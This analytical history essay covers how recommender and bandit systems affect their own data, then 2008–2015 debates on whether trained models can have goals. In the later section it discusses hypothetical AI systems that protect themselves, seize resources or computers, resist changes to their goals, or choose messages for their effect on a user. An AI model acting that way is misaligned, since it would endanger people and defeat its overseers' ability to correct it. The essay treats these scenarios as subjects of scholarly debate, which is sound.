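Xavier Amatriain, who worked on Netflix's recommendations, called rating prediction a "proxy question" that was easier to evaluate than the real one. His *Big & Personal* (2013) describes how the company used the results of its contest. After a year, the leading team had improved on Cinematch by 8.43% with a combination of 107 algorithms, after more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix took the two best algorithms. One was matrix factorisation, which gives each customer and each film a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The other was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns which ratings tend to occur together. Their errors were 0.8914 and 0.8990,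 and a simple blend of the two reduced the error to 0.88. Engineers then had to adapt both methods, built for 100 million ratings, to handle more than 5 billion before customers could benefit.

The entry that won the million-dollar Netflix Prize blended hundreds of models. Popular Science reported Netflix's statement that the 10.06% improvement in accuracy meant customers were twice as satisfied with the recommendations. But when Netflix's engineers measured some of the new methods, they decided the extra accuracy did not justify the work of deploying them.

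By then Netflix was also moving from DVDs to streaming. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, explain that when Netflix posted DVDs, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched a film. With streaming, the company could see what people watched, when, and on which device, and which recommendations they had passed over. In 2015 Netflix still used algorithms from the contest to predict ratings, but its recommender had become a collection of ranking algorithms that influenced the choice of about 80% of the hours people streamed.

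Netflix compared versions of these algorithms in A/B tests, which show different versions to different groups of members. The tests focused on how many members kept their subscriptions and how much they watched over the medium term. Amatriain wrote that a recommender should maximise the probability that a member picks something and enjoys it enough "to come back to the service", which is the return probability from the news site example. Each ranking model could still be an ordinary function fitted to past viewing, but staff then compared how the groups behaved and kept the version that did better. A model's training objective therefore only partly explains why it was deployed rather than another.

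### A bookshop that planned ahead

Four years before the Netflix Prize, a small Israeli online bookshop called Mitos began running a recommender that took later purchases into account when choosing what to suggest. In *An MDP-Based Recommender System*, Shani, Heckerman and Brafman (2005) objected that typical recommenders treated their task as a prediction problem. In their example, an electronics shop can suggest a video camera, which the customer will buy with probability 0.5, or a video recorder, which the customer will buy with probability 0.6. The camera may be the better suggestion even if its own sale brings in less, because people who buy cameras come back for accessories.

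The bookshop's recommender used a Markov decision process. The state was the sequence of up to three books that a customer had most recently put in the basket. The action was a list of books to recommend, and the reward was the shop's profit. To estimate the transition probabilities, the researchers first fitted a purely predictive model to earlier sales, which gave the probability of each next purchase when the shop recommended nothing. They then assumed that recommending a book multiplies its probability of being bought by a factor above 1, and that leaving it out multiplies it by a factor below 1. The shop updated these initial estimates every two or three weeks, using what customers had actually done.

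Write $p_1(r\mid s)$ for the probability that a customer in state $s$ buys book $r$ if the shop recommends it, and $p_0(r\mid s)$ for the probability if it does not. Write $V(s\cdot r)$ for the value of the state that follows the purchase, which includes the profit on the book and the expected profit on later ones. The shop should recommend the books with the largest

$$\Delta(s,r)=\big[p_1(r\mid s)-p_0(r\mid s)\big]\,V(s\cdot r)$$

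An invented example shows how far this can depart from prediction. Suppose recommending a bestseller raises the probability that a customer buys it from 0.30 to 0.32, and the purchase is worth 50 shekels. Then $\Delta$ is 1 shekel. If recommending the first volume of a trilogy raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.10, and the purchase is worth 80 shekels because it may lead to sales of the other two volumes, $\Delta$ is 4 shekels. A predictor would put the bestseller first, because the customer is six times as likely to buy it without a recommendation.

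Shani and colleagues compared the decision process with the predictive model on the shop's own customers. The site gave each visitor a random basket number, and its last binary digit determined which system's recommendations the visitor saw. The researchers left out the first purchase in each session, since the customer made it before seeing any recommendations in the basket. Average profit per session was 28% higher with the decision process. If the two systems were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time, so the evidence is too weak to meet the usual 5% threshold.

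Shani and colleagues also ran a simulation, in which the best policy earned 118.5 shekels and a policy of recommending the most likely purchases earned 117.0. The simulated customers behaved exactly as the model assumed, so the best policy was bound to win, and only the 1.3% margin is informative. The margin was small partly because real customers bought an average of only 1.97 items, which left few later purchases to plan for. A true gain of a few percent would be consistent with both the simulation and the noisy live result. They remarked that the predictive model alone seemed to give very good results.

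They also wanted to compare customers who saw recommendations with customers who saw none. The owner refused to split visitors because the two groups would have had different experiences of the site, but agreed to switch the recommender off for a week. Profit per session was 17% lower that week than the next, when the recommender was on again. Something else that changed between the two weeks may have caused part of the difference.

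### Acting without a future: contextual bandits

Many companies treated their task as a contextual bandit problem, which lies between supervised learning and a full Markov decision process. The system receives some information about the present case (the context), chooses an action and receives a reward. The action does not affect the next case, as it could in a full Markov decision process. The system learns only the reward for the action it took, whereas supervised learning would supply the correct answer. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines has to play them to find out which pays best.

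That second difference can prevent an ordinary predictor from correcting a mistake. Suppose a site has shown article A 10,000 times and readers have clicked on it 5% of the time. It has shown article B 100 times and, by bad luck, received only four clicks, although B's true click rate is 6%. A rule that always shows the article with the higher estimated rate will now show A forever, and the error will remain because the site collects no more data on B. The model would even do very well in a test on recent records, because they contain only A, whose click rate it estimates accurately.

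A bandit algorithm therefore has to explore, sometimes choosing an action that looks worse in order to learn more about it. One method adds to each estimate a bonus that shrinks as data accumulate, such as $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$ for an article shown $n$ times. With $\alpha=0.2$, A scores $0.05+0.002=0.052$ and B scores $0.04+0.02=0.06$, so the site shows B. If B's true rate were 4%, its score would fall to 0.044 after 2,500 showings, and the site would return to A well before then.

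Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, applied this idea to the most prominent panel on Yahoo!'s front page. Editors maintained a pool of articles, and the algorithm had to pick one to highlight for each visitor. Their method, LinUCB, describes a visitor and an article $a$ at time $t$ by a list of numbers $x_{t,a}$, and estimates the click rate as a weighted sum of these numbers with weights $\hat\theta_a$. It then picks

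$$a_t=\arg\max_a\left(x_{t,a}^{\top}\hat\theta_a+\alpha\sqrt{x_{t,a}^{\top}A_a^{-1}x_{t,a}}\right)$$

The first term is the estimate and the second is the bonus. Each time the site shows article $a$, the matrix $A_a$ grows in a way that reflects who saw it. An article that many teenagers but few pensioners have seen therefore gets a small bonus for the next teenager and a large one for the next pensioner.

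Li and colleagues found evaluation in this setting "frustratingly difficult" compared with supervised learning, because a record of clicks on one article does not show whether the visitor would have clicked on another. They solved the problem with records from May 2009, when Yahoo! showed randomly chosen articles on a random sample of page views. To test a new algorithm, they went through these records one at a time and had the algorithm choose an article for each. If its choice matched the article Yahoo! had shown, they counted the result and let the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise they discarded the record. With $K$ articles in the pool, the method keeps on average one record in $K$, and Li and colleagues proved that the kept records have the same distribution as if the algorithm had been running on the live site.

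"A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation" used 4.7 million records to tune the algorithms and about 36 million to compare them. A simple method that ignored who the visitor was, and explored by occasionally showing a random article, got 1.596 times as many clicks as random choice. LinUCB got 1.795 times as many, 12.5% more than the simple method. Careful exploration helped most when data were scarce. When the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data, a version of LinUCB that carried information from one article to another got 20.1% more clicks than the simple method.

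The proof assumes that visits are i.i.d., which Li and colleagues thought might be reasonable for different users. It is less reasonable for one person's successive visits, since a disappointing article today could make that person less likely to return tomorrow. Li and colleagues wrote of maximising clicks "in the long run", but the best policy in their formulation always shows the article with the highest click rate for the current visitor. The long run matters only for estimating click rates. In the news site example, such an algorithm would learn both click rates correctly and settle on the article that drives readers away.

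### Users, advertisers and other models

Advertisers and users both react to a search engine's advertising system. Advertisers bid for places beside search results. The engine predicts how likely a user is to click on each advertisement, and combines this prediction with the bid to decide which advertisements to show, where to put them and what to charge. If engineers change the predictor, some advertisers find they are paying more for fewer clicks and change their bids. Users who keep seeing irrelevant advertisements stop looking at them. Both reactions change the data that engineers use to fit the next predictor.

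*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) studied Microsoft's search engine, Bing, as a learning system that interacts with its environment. It used causal inference, the study of what would happen if somebody intervened, to predict the consequences of changing the system. An accurate predictor can fail badly at this. For example, users might click on 10% of the advertisements at the top of the page and 2% of those at the side. Moving an advertisement from the side to the top would not necessarily raise its rate to 10%, because the engine had already put the most promising advertisements at the top.

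If the old system made some of its choices at random, engineers can correct for this by reweighting the records. Let $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ be the probability that the old system took action $a$ in context $x$, and $\pi_1(a\mid x)$ the probability under a proposed replacement. From $n$ records with rewards $r_i$, the estimated average reward of the replacement is

$$\hat V(\pi_1)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_1(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

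If the old system put an advertisement at the top with probability 0.2 and the new one would do so with probability 0.6, engineers count each click the advertisement received there three times. This corrects for the change in the system's choices, but not for people's reactions to them. Advertisers made the recorded bids in response to the old system. If the new system raises prices, they will bid differently, so engineers need some account of how advertisers behave before they can say what the change will earn.

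In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers listed the long-term costs to companies of deploying learned models quickly, including those caused by feedback loops. They noted that live models often influence their own behaviour if engineers update them over time, which makes it hard to predict before release what a model will do. The loops are harder to notice when they work slowly, for instance because engineers seldom retrain the model.

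In a direct feedback loop, such as the one that affected article B, a model influences which data it will later learn from. Sculley and colleagues called bandit algorithms the "theoretically correct solution" but wrote that engineers commonly used standard supervised learning instead, because bandit algorithms do not necessarily cope with the number of possible actions in real problems. They suggested adding some randomness to the model's choices or keeping part of the data free from the model's influence.

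In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through their effects on the world. On a shopping site, one model might choose which products to show and another which reviews to show beside them. Improving the first model changes what people click on, which changes the data for the second. The systems can belong to different companies. If two investment firms each use a model to predict share prices, a bug in one model can move prices and change what the other model buys. The team behind each model could accurately describe it as a function fitted to data without knowing that the loop existed.

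### Why the i.i.d. assumption fails for a system that acts

These cases have a common mathematical form. Suppose a system with policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$. It takes the action $\pi(s)$, and its surroundings move to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))$. If $d_\pi^t$ is the distribution of states at step $t$, then

$$d_\pi^{t+1}(s')=\sum_s d_\pi^t(s)\,P\big(s'\mid s,\pi(s)\big)$$

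The states are not independent, because each depends on the one before, and they are not identically distributed, because $d_\pi^{t+1}$ generally differs from $d_\pi^t$. A drifting climate breaks the i.i.d. assumption too, but when a system acts, the distribution of states also depends on the system's own policy, the $\pi$ on the right-hand side of the equation. The guarantee for $M$ candidate functions relied on scoring them all on one sample, but a sample collected under one policy may not represent the states that other policies would reach. In a contextual bandit problem, $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the same for every $s$ and $a$, so $\pi$ drops out of the equation.

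Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed how badly a policy that learns to copy an expert can perform because its actions affect its later inputs. A competent driver, for example, stays in the lane, so recordings of good driving contain few images of the road from the verge. A policy that drifts towards the verge then has to steer from images unlike almost any in its training data. Dean Pomerleau, whose neural network steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, had already met this problem and dealt with it by adding artificially shifted camera images, with corrected steering directions, to the training data.

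Suppose the learned policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert meets, and the task lasts $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. As long as the policy has made no mistake, it is in a situation the expert could have been in, so its chance of making the first mistake at step $t$ is at most about $\varepsilon$. In the worst case it never recovers, and pays the full cost on each of the $T-t+1$ steps from then on. Adding up over all possible times of the first mistake gives

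$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

This is why the theorem's limit is $\varepsilon T^2$. Under the i.i.d. assumption, the expected number of mistakes would be only $\varepsilon T$.

Take $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $T=100$. The policy agrees with the expert 99% of the time on the expert's own record, and the number of mistakes it makes when it is in control depends on what a mistake leads to:

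| After a mistake | Expected mistakes in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Somebody restores the correct situation at once | 1 |
| The error persists until a second one cancels it | 28.7 |
| Every later step is also wrong | 37.2 |
| Limit from the theorem, $\varepsilon T^2$ | 100 |

The second row uses Kääriäinen's formula for sequence prediction. The third sums $1-0.99^t$, the probability that the first mistake has happened by step $t$, over the 100 steps. The limit of 100 is uninformative because a 100-step task cannot contain more than 100 mistakes. All of these policies would get the same score on a held-out part of the expert's record, so a standard test would not distinguish a nearly perfect driver from one that spends a third of the journey off the road.

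### Learning from one's own mistakes: DAgger

A year later, Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and an ordinary supervised learning algorithm fits a policy to the record.
2. The learned policy performs the task, perhaps with the expert taking over some of the time, and the program saves every situation that comes up.
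3. The expert states what the right action would have been in each of these situations.
4. The program adds the new pairs of situations and correct actions to all the old ones and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the program keeps the policy that does best in validation.

If the first policy drifts towards the edge of the road, the next set of examples will include the view from there and the expert's advice to steer back. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game, with a human player as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. They reported that it outperformed earlier approaches.

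How much DAgger can help depends on whether mistakes are reversible. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the average error of the best single policy on all the situations collected in $N$ rounds. With unlimited data in each round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, one of the policies satisfies

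$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

where $J$ is the total cost, $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with $T$. If the expert can always get back on course within a few steps, $u$ stays the same however long the task is, and the extra cost grows only linearly in $T$. With $T=100$, $\varepsilon_N=0.01$ and $u=5$, for example, the main term is 5. On a mountain road without a barrier, one wrong turn can cost the rest of the journey. Then $u$ can be as large as $T$, the main term is again 100, and the guarantee is no better than before. There is also a price in $\varepsilon_N$. It may be higher than the original $\varepsilon$, because the policy now has to be right in a wider range of situations.

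DAgger turns the sequential problem into a series of supervised ones. The final policy is still a function that a standard algorithm has fitted to labelled examples, and the difference lies in how people collected the examples. The procedure doesn't require the policy to work out the effects of its actions. The policy learns to steer back from the edge of the road because the expert labelled examples of that situation with the correct steering.

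### Why the sequential view remained a specialism

The bookshop project and DAgger show that some machine learning researchers understood systems that affect their own inputs, and published their work at the field's main venues. Sculley and colleagues show that engineers at a leading company understood such systems too, but mostly used supervised learning anyway. A better explanation than ignorance is that the sequential view was harder to work with and often promised little benefit.

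Data were the most obvious obstacle. Anybody could download 100 million film ratings from Netflix, but testing a recommender in use required a working shop. In their 2002 conference paper, an earlier version of the bookshop study, Shani, Brafman and Heckerman wrote that commercial sites were hard to persuade to use experimental systems and "nearly impossible" to persuade to compare two of them. They therefore evaluated only the predictive half of their recommender. The standard test, which they called "useless" for their purpose, rewards guessing what customers buy unprompted. The full system would have scored worse on it than the simple predictor because it recommends what is most valuable to the shop.

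Experiments on live customers also cost money. A reinforcement learning system that starts without knowledge acts at random until it has learned something, and no shop would accept that, so the bookshop's recommender started from a predictive model. It still had to explore after that. The first of its three recommendations was always the one with the highest estimated value, but it chose the other two partly at random, so the shop gave up some likely sales to improve the estimates. DAgger needs an expert willing to label thousands of situations that a bad policy led to.

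Even with a large set of random records, offline evaluation quickly runs out of usable data as sequences get longer. Suppose Yahoo! had wanted to test a policy over five successive visits by the same reader, with 20 articles to choose from each time. Li and colleagues' method keeps one record in 20 when each visit counts separately, so 36 million records would leave 1.8 million. A whole sequence is usable only if all five recorded articles match the policy's choices, which happens once in $20^5$, or 3.2 million, sequences. The same 36 million records make up 7.2 million sequences of five visits, of which about two would remain. Other estimators can make better use of the data, but the chance of a match still shrinks with every step.

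A company had to weigh these costs against gains that might be as small as the 1.3% in the bookshop simulation. It could also get some of the benefit without sequential mathematics, as Netflix did, by fitting several ordinary predictors and running an A/B test to see which kept the most customers.

The way the work was divided made it easy to keep thinking of the model as a predictor. Sculley and colleagues estimated that a mature system might contain at most 5% machine learning code, with the rest moving data in and out of it. They also warned against separating researchers too strictly from engineers. Where this happened, the researchers could truthfully say that their code estimated the probability of a click. Other people maintained the separate files of code that showed the top-scoring item to a customer, recorded the response and fed it into the next round of training.

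## Why talk of machine goals sounded confused, 2008–2015

While engineers described their recommenders as click predictors, a few writers outside mainstream machine learning warned about machines with goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal would give an advanced system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. The Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made similar arguments, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People who fitted functions to data for a living could readily reply that a fitted function is not the kind of thing that has goals.

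### The objection in four steps

Spelled out, the reply has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A trained model is a function from inputs to outputs.
2. The loss belongs to the training procedure. Engineers use it to choose the function, but it is not part of the function they choose.
3. A function computes an output. It does not want anything.
4. So it is a category mistake to say that a trained model has goals.

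A category mistake applies a description to the wrong kind of thing, as when somebody asks what Tuesday weighs. Calling talk of machine goals a category mistake is therefore a stronger claim than saying that today's models happen to have no goals. If the stronger claim is right, researchers have no reason to look for a goal inside any model, however capable.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) records what the three machine learning researchers told the grant-making organisation that spring. They described machine learning, very broadly, as designing an algorithm to make predictions from data, and loosely compared training a neural network to running a linear regression. They listed the loss function among the settings that engineers fix before training, along with the number of layers. Amodei was working on speech recognition at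 Baidu, where the best systems still got about 30% of words wrong in noisy surroundings, and changing the loss was one of several small adjustments that might reduce the errors. Researchers who treat the loss as one more setting to adjust are unlikely to think of it as the model's goal.

The three researchers set reinforcement learning apart because actions can affect later actions, whereas predictions, they said, do not affect later predictions. That is true of a speech recogniser tested on recordings, but not of a click model that determines what people see. They also reported that the recent successes of supervised learning had led many researchers to recast their own problems in that form.

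None of the three drew the conclusion in step 4. Amodei and Steinhardt were advising the same organisation on risks from AI, so people could accept the first two premises and still worry about machine goals. The third premise is much harder to find in print as a claim about fitted models. The four steps are therefore a reconstruction of an attitude rather than a summary of a published argument.

### Labels that flatter a program

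Part of the attitude predated the statistical picture. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, wrote that artificial intelligence had always been on the border of respectability, and criticised the habits that kept it there, including giving parts of a program names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. In a passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is, "until proven innocent", merely begging the question, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's later summarised the mistake as naming code after what you would like it to do.

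The renaming test is a good one, and some programs pass it. The delivery planner of the 1980s stored a description of the desired situation under the name GOAL. If we rename that description G0034, the planner still works towards whatever it describes, and if we replace the description, the planner works towards something else. The name GOAL was fair, at least in this limited sense. It would be an empty label in a program where no other part of the code ever read that field. McDermott's point puts the burden of proof on whoever uses the word, but they can sometimes meet it.

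Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher at Berkeley, gave the word "neuron" similar treatment in an interview with Gomes (2014), in *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*. Each "neuron" in a deep network is "really a cartoon", he said, a weighted sum passed through a nonlinearity. Statisticians had been using exactly the same piece since the 1950s under the name of logistic regression:

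$$\hat y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b)}}$$

A statistician reads the output $\hat y$ of a logistic regression as the estimated probability that a patient has a disease, and a neural network researcher may read it as the activity of a cell. The numbers are the same, so the biological name adds nothing. But this argument covers only a single unit, and knowing what each unit is does not tell us everything a network of them can do. For example, with two inputs that are each 0 or 1, no single logistic regression can pick out the cases where exactly one input is 1, but a network of three such units can.

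Jordan thought the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will one day run away from human control, was partly philosophy and partly literature, and it gave him no ideas for algorithms. He also thought vision was far from solved, since a program might report a cup in a scene but could not work out what would happen if somebody sat on something there. These doubts about usefulness and capability do not depend on whether a function can have a goal. Jordan also included action in the field. In an online question session a few weeks earlier, excerpted in FastML's *Michael Jordan on deep learning*, he described machine learning as "statistical inference and decision-making". The problems he met in industry included data whose distribution changes and experiments to test whether one thing causes another.

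### What other sceptics put on record

From 2011 to 2013 the blogger Alexander Kruel emailed researchers a list of questions about AI and its risks. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces the latest version of the questions. Kruel asked when AI would match people at science and programming, how hard it would then be to surpass them, whether such a system could quickly make itself vastly superhuman, and how likely human extinction was as a result. He did not ask whether a machine could have goals, so most of the answers concern dates and capabilities.

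Michael Littman, who worked on reinforcement learning, gave a 1% chance that a human-level system would become superhuman within five years. He argued in *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI* that a machine would have to experiment in the real world, because anything short of that can suggest solutions but cannot properly evaluate them. He had no need to deny that machines act. Paul Cohen, an AI researcher at the University of Arizona, put the risk of extinction near zero because human-level reasoning was still well out of reach. Pei Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, rejected the demand for a proof of safety, but he assumed that AI systems would have motivations and thought people would have to educate them.

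The answer closest to the category-mistake argument came from the AI researcher William Uther. He told Kruel that most of his colleagues were working on AI as a tool that is given a task and tries to figure out how to do it. They were building "artificial intelligence, not artificial self-motivation". Uther was describing what researchers intended to build, which leaves open what they might build by accident. His description also implies that the machine has a kind of goal, since a system that tries to figure out how to do a task is working towards something, even if a person chose the task.

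The liveliest public exchange took place in November 2014 on Edge.org, a website where scientists debate ideas. It began with *The Myth Of AI* by Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its face recognition. Lanier (2014) called AI a "fake thing" that added religious thinking to a technical subject. He argued that the subject would sound duller and make more sense if researchers talked about pattern classification instead. This argument is close to the fitted-function picture, and it supports the reconstruction better than the rest of the Edge debate does.

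Lanier also described the feedback loops of recommender systems. He argued that unless a site can observe people it has never influenced, it has only "a system that measures which manipulations work". He saw this as "a rise of nonsense", not of evil. But a company that keeps retraining its models on such measurements will tend to show people whatever influences them most, even if the models are only pattern classifiers. This was a good reason to ask what these systems were steering towards, though Lanier dismissed talk of autonomous machines in the same essay.

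In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), MIRI replied to several other contributors. The psychologist Steven Pinker had written that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Pinker defined intelligence as finding new means to a goal, and objected only to the assumption that the goal would be domination. His remark sounds similar to the third premise but differs from it, because a machine could still receive a goal from its designers. MIRI agreed that intelligence and goals are separate, and answered that a machine would not need hostile motives. A machine whose goal was to compute as many digits of pi as possible, for example, would benefit from taking over more computers.

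The physicist Lee Smolin thought the warnings rested on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. MIRI denied this and said it expected human-level AI later than the most-cited AI researchers did. The median researcher in a recent survey had given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. The writer Kevin Kelly could not see why an AI would benefit from making itself unalterable. MIRI answered that a system is more likely to achieve its present goal if nobody changes that goal. Both Kelly and MIRI were discussing what a system with goals would do.

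### A tool that reports its plans

The phrase "category error" appears in Holden Karnofsky's essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend the institute to donors. He used Google Maps as his example. The program scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and shows the user the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings and ask again, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into taking it.

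Karnofsky described two kinds of program with the same first step. Each uses a data set $D$ to calculate which action $A$ would make some quantity $P$ as large as possible:

$$A^*=\arg\max_A\ \hat P(A\mid D)$$

An agent then carries out $A^*$. A tool only displays it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Karnofsky wrote that describing the tool as "wanting" something was a category error. He conceded that one could fit a utility function to Google Maps's actions, but one could do that with any set of actions.

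This argument differs from the four steps because Karnofsky's tool does contain an objective. It searches for the largest $P$, but it has no instruction to act on the answer. Karnofsky was disputing an assumption he found in Omohundro's paper, which defined an artificial intelligence as a system with "goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". He replied that practically all existing software could run as a tool, and that software with far greater abilities probably could too. People could then test its plans before using them. In an example from *Tools versus agents*, somebody asks a program how to prevent human suffering. The program lists two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases, and a person chooses.

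Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky 2012), which disputed, among other claims, the one about ordinary software. A computer reallocates its memory without asking permission, and a car changes its fuel mix without first suggesting it to the driver. Trading programs place orders within microseconds. Much of the world's code acts without asking, but we notice the programs that present us with options because those are the ones we look at.

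His more important objection concerned the second step. When a program plans a drive, a map is explanation enough. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations, which no person could read. A program with a plan for curing cancer would have to select what to tell people. Suppose it selects the message $m$ that should leave the user with the most accurate beliefs:

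$$m^*=\arg\max_m\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{accuracy of the user's beliefs}\mid m\big]$$

This has the same form as an agent's choice, with the message as the action. The program now chooses its outputs by their effects on a person. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a program tells a patient that death is certain and near. The patient may then despair and die, which makes the message accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. A fixed display rule avoids this problem, but then nothing ensures that people will understand a complicated plan.

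In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal exact. He suggested a program that would calculate the best policy for AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that would need unlimited computing power, and print it in readable form. Before using the policy, people would ask questions about it and adjust the objective until the results looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts its inputs by combining an enormous number of programs, each of which might represent the world in terms no person would recognise. He said its policy is just a set of instructions for sending signals, which nobody has a way to translate. He added that it would be hard to say why the winning entry for the Netflix Prize recommended a film, because it blended many models. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good tools for seeing why.

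Karnofsky was right that a plan on paper does less harm than a plan in action, and that people can learn from reading it. But he said his proposal required programmers to be able to separate the step that scores actions from the step that carries them out, and this condition turned out to matter a great deal. Programmers can do this in Google Maps because they wrote the scoring code. A network that turns a camera image directly into a steering angle may have no separate scoring step. Engineers can disconnect it from the steering wheel and print the angles, but the list would not show which alternatives the network had compared, if any, or its basis for selecting one.

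### GiveWell's search for the reasons, 2015

GiveWell kept working on the subject, first asking why mainstream computer scientists had shown so little interest in these arguments. Its staff interviewed several senior researchers in 2014, including Thomas Dietterich and Tom Mitchell, and attended a conference on AI risk. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reports that the staff found the Edge discussion broadly representative of the case against worrying, and largely unconvincing.

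GiveWell agreed with the computer scientist Stuart Russell that the real concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions" in pursuit of an objective that leaves out something people care about. Russell had told the Edge contributors that many of them were instead answering the weakest version of the argument, in which machines spontaneously become conscious and evil. If a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a program divides 100 hectares between wheat and woodland, and its objective counts only wheat. The best plan by that objective is 100 hectares of wheat and no woodland. The program needs a search and an incomplete objective to reach this plan, whether or not it wants anything in the way a person does.

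GiveWell had its own doubts. To GiveWell, losing control of an advanced AI seemed to require that the system work as an agent, meaning that it would identify possible actions, estimate their consequences with a model of the world, score those consequences and select an action with a high score. GiveWell thought people would probably build such agents eventually, but might build other kinds of powerful tools first. Its list of uncertainties also covers timing, the breadth of a system's abilities and the speed of progress. The list does not include the claim that a model is only a function and therefore cannot have goals. If that was a common reason for ignoring the subject, there is little sign of it in GiveWell's review, which was the most thorough search for such reasons.

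The condition was sensible, but it concerned what engineers would decide to build. A footnote quotes Steinhardt, who wrote in 2015 that an AI's model of reality is flexibly learned from data, while its goal is "hard-coded in almost all situations". On this view, the goal is something a programmer puts in, so if nobody built an agent, there would be no goal to worry about. This made it hard to see that training might produce a scoring step that nobody had designed.

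The review also contains evidence that not everybody in the field thought in terms of fitted functions. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. GiveWell quotes its opening, which says that AI research had focused for the last 20 years on "the construction of intelligent agents", meaning systems that perceive and act in some environment. Dietterich and Mitchell signed it, as did Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the leading figures in deep learning. GiveWell was unsure how many signatories meant to endorse research on loss of control, but they presumably did not find the word "agent" meaningless, since they signed a letter that described their field as building agents.

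### Where the argument goes wrong

A greenhouse heater is enough to test the four steps. Suppose somebody records how an experienced gardener adjusts the heating, and linear regression on the record gives the rule

$$\pi(s)=\frac{20-s}{2}$$

where $s$ is the temperature in degrees and the output is the change that the heater should produce over the next hour. If the greenhouse starts at 12 degrees, the rule asks for 4 more and the temperature becomes 16, then 18, 19 and 19.5. From 28 degrees it falls to 24, 22 and 21. If somebody opens a window for a while, the temperature drops and then returns towards 20.

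The first two premises are true of this rule. It is a function with two fitted parameters, and the loss was the squared difference between its outputs and the gardener's adjustments. That loss contained no target temperature, and engineers deleted it after the fitting. Yet the rule and the heater together steer the greenhouse to 20 degrees. The second premise therefore shows that a training objective is not automatically an internal goal, but not that the trained system steers towards nothing.

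The rule still falls short of being an agent. If an electrician connects the heater backwards, so that every output has the opposite effect, the temperature goes from 12 to 8, then to 2 and then to −7. The rule keeps giving the answers that used to work. A second program might store a target $g$ and an estimate $k$ of how much one unit of output changes the temperature:

$$\pi(s,k,g)=\frac{g-s}{2k}$$

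With $g=20$ and $k=1$, the program behaves exactly like the fitted rule. After measuring that $k$ is now −1, it outputs −4 at 12 degrees, and the temperature rises to 16 as before. If somebody changes $g$ to 25, it steers the temperature to 25. The program has an internal goal because it represents an objective and uses it to choose outputs according to their effects. It is also a function of three inputs, so being a function does not rule out having a goal. Every policy is a function, including those of Google Maps, Deep Blue and AIXI.

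Machine learning researchers routinely say that a model recognises faces or predicts clicks, and they mean that a computer running the model does so. A defender could use the third premise to argue that a function is, strictly speaking, only a list that pairs inputs with outputs, and that lists don't want things. But lists don't recognise or predict things either, so researchers who use those verbs can't rule out "pursues" merely because a model is a function. They need a reason that concerns the particular model.

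In 2012 there was often good reason to deny that a model had goals. A network that reads postcodes has no influence on the next envelope, and its behaviour can be explained without goals. Most models of the time were like this, so the conclusion that they had no goals was probably true, even though the argument for it was bad. McDermott's demand for proof still stands. To show that a trained network has an internal goal, somebody would have to find the parameters or internal signals that play the part of $g$, change them, and see the network work towards something else. Researchers were only starting to develop methods for this. Open Philanthropy's notes describe a blog post in which Olah could picture what a network did at each layer because he had chosen networks narrow enough to draw. According to the notes, he had since begun to work on larger networks at Google.

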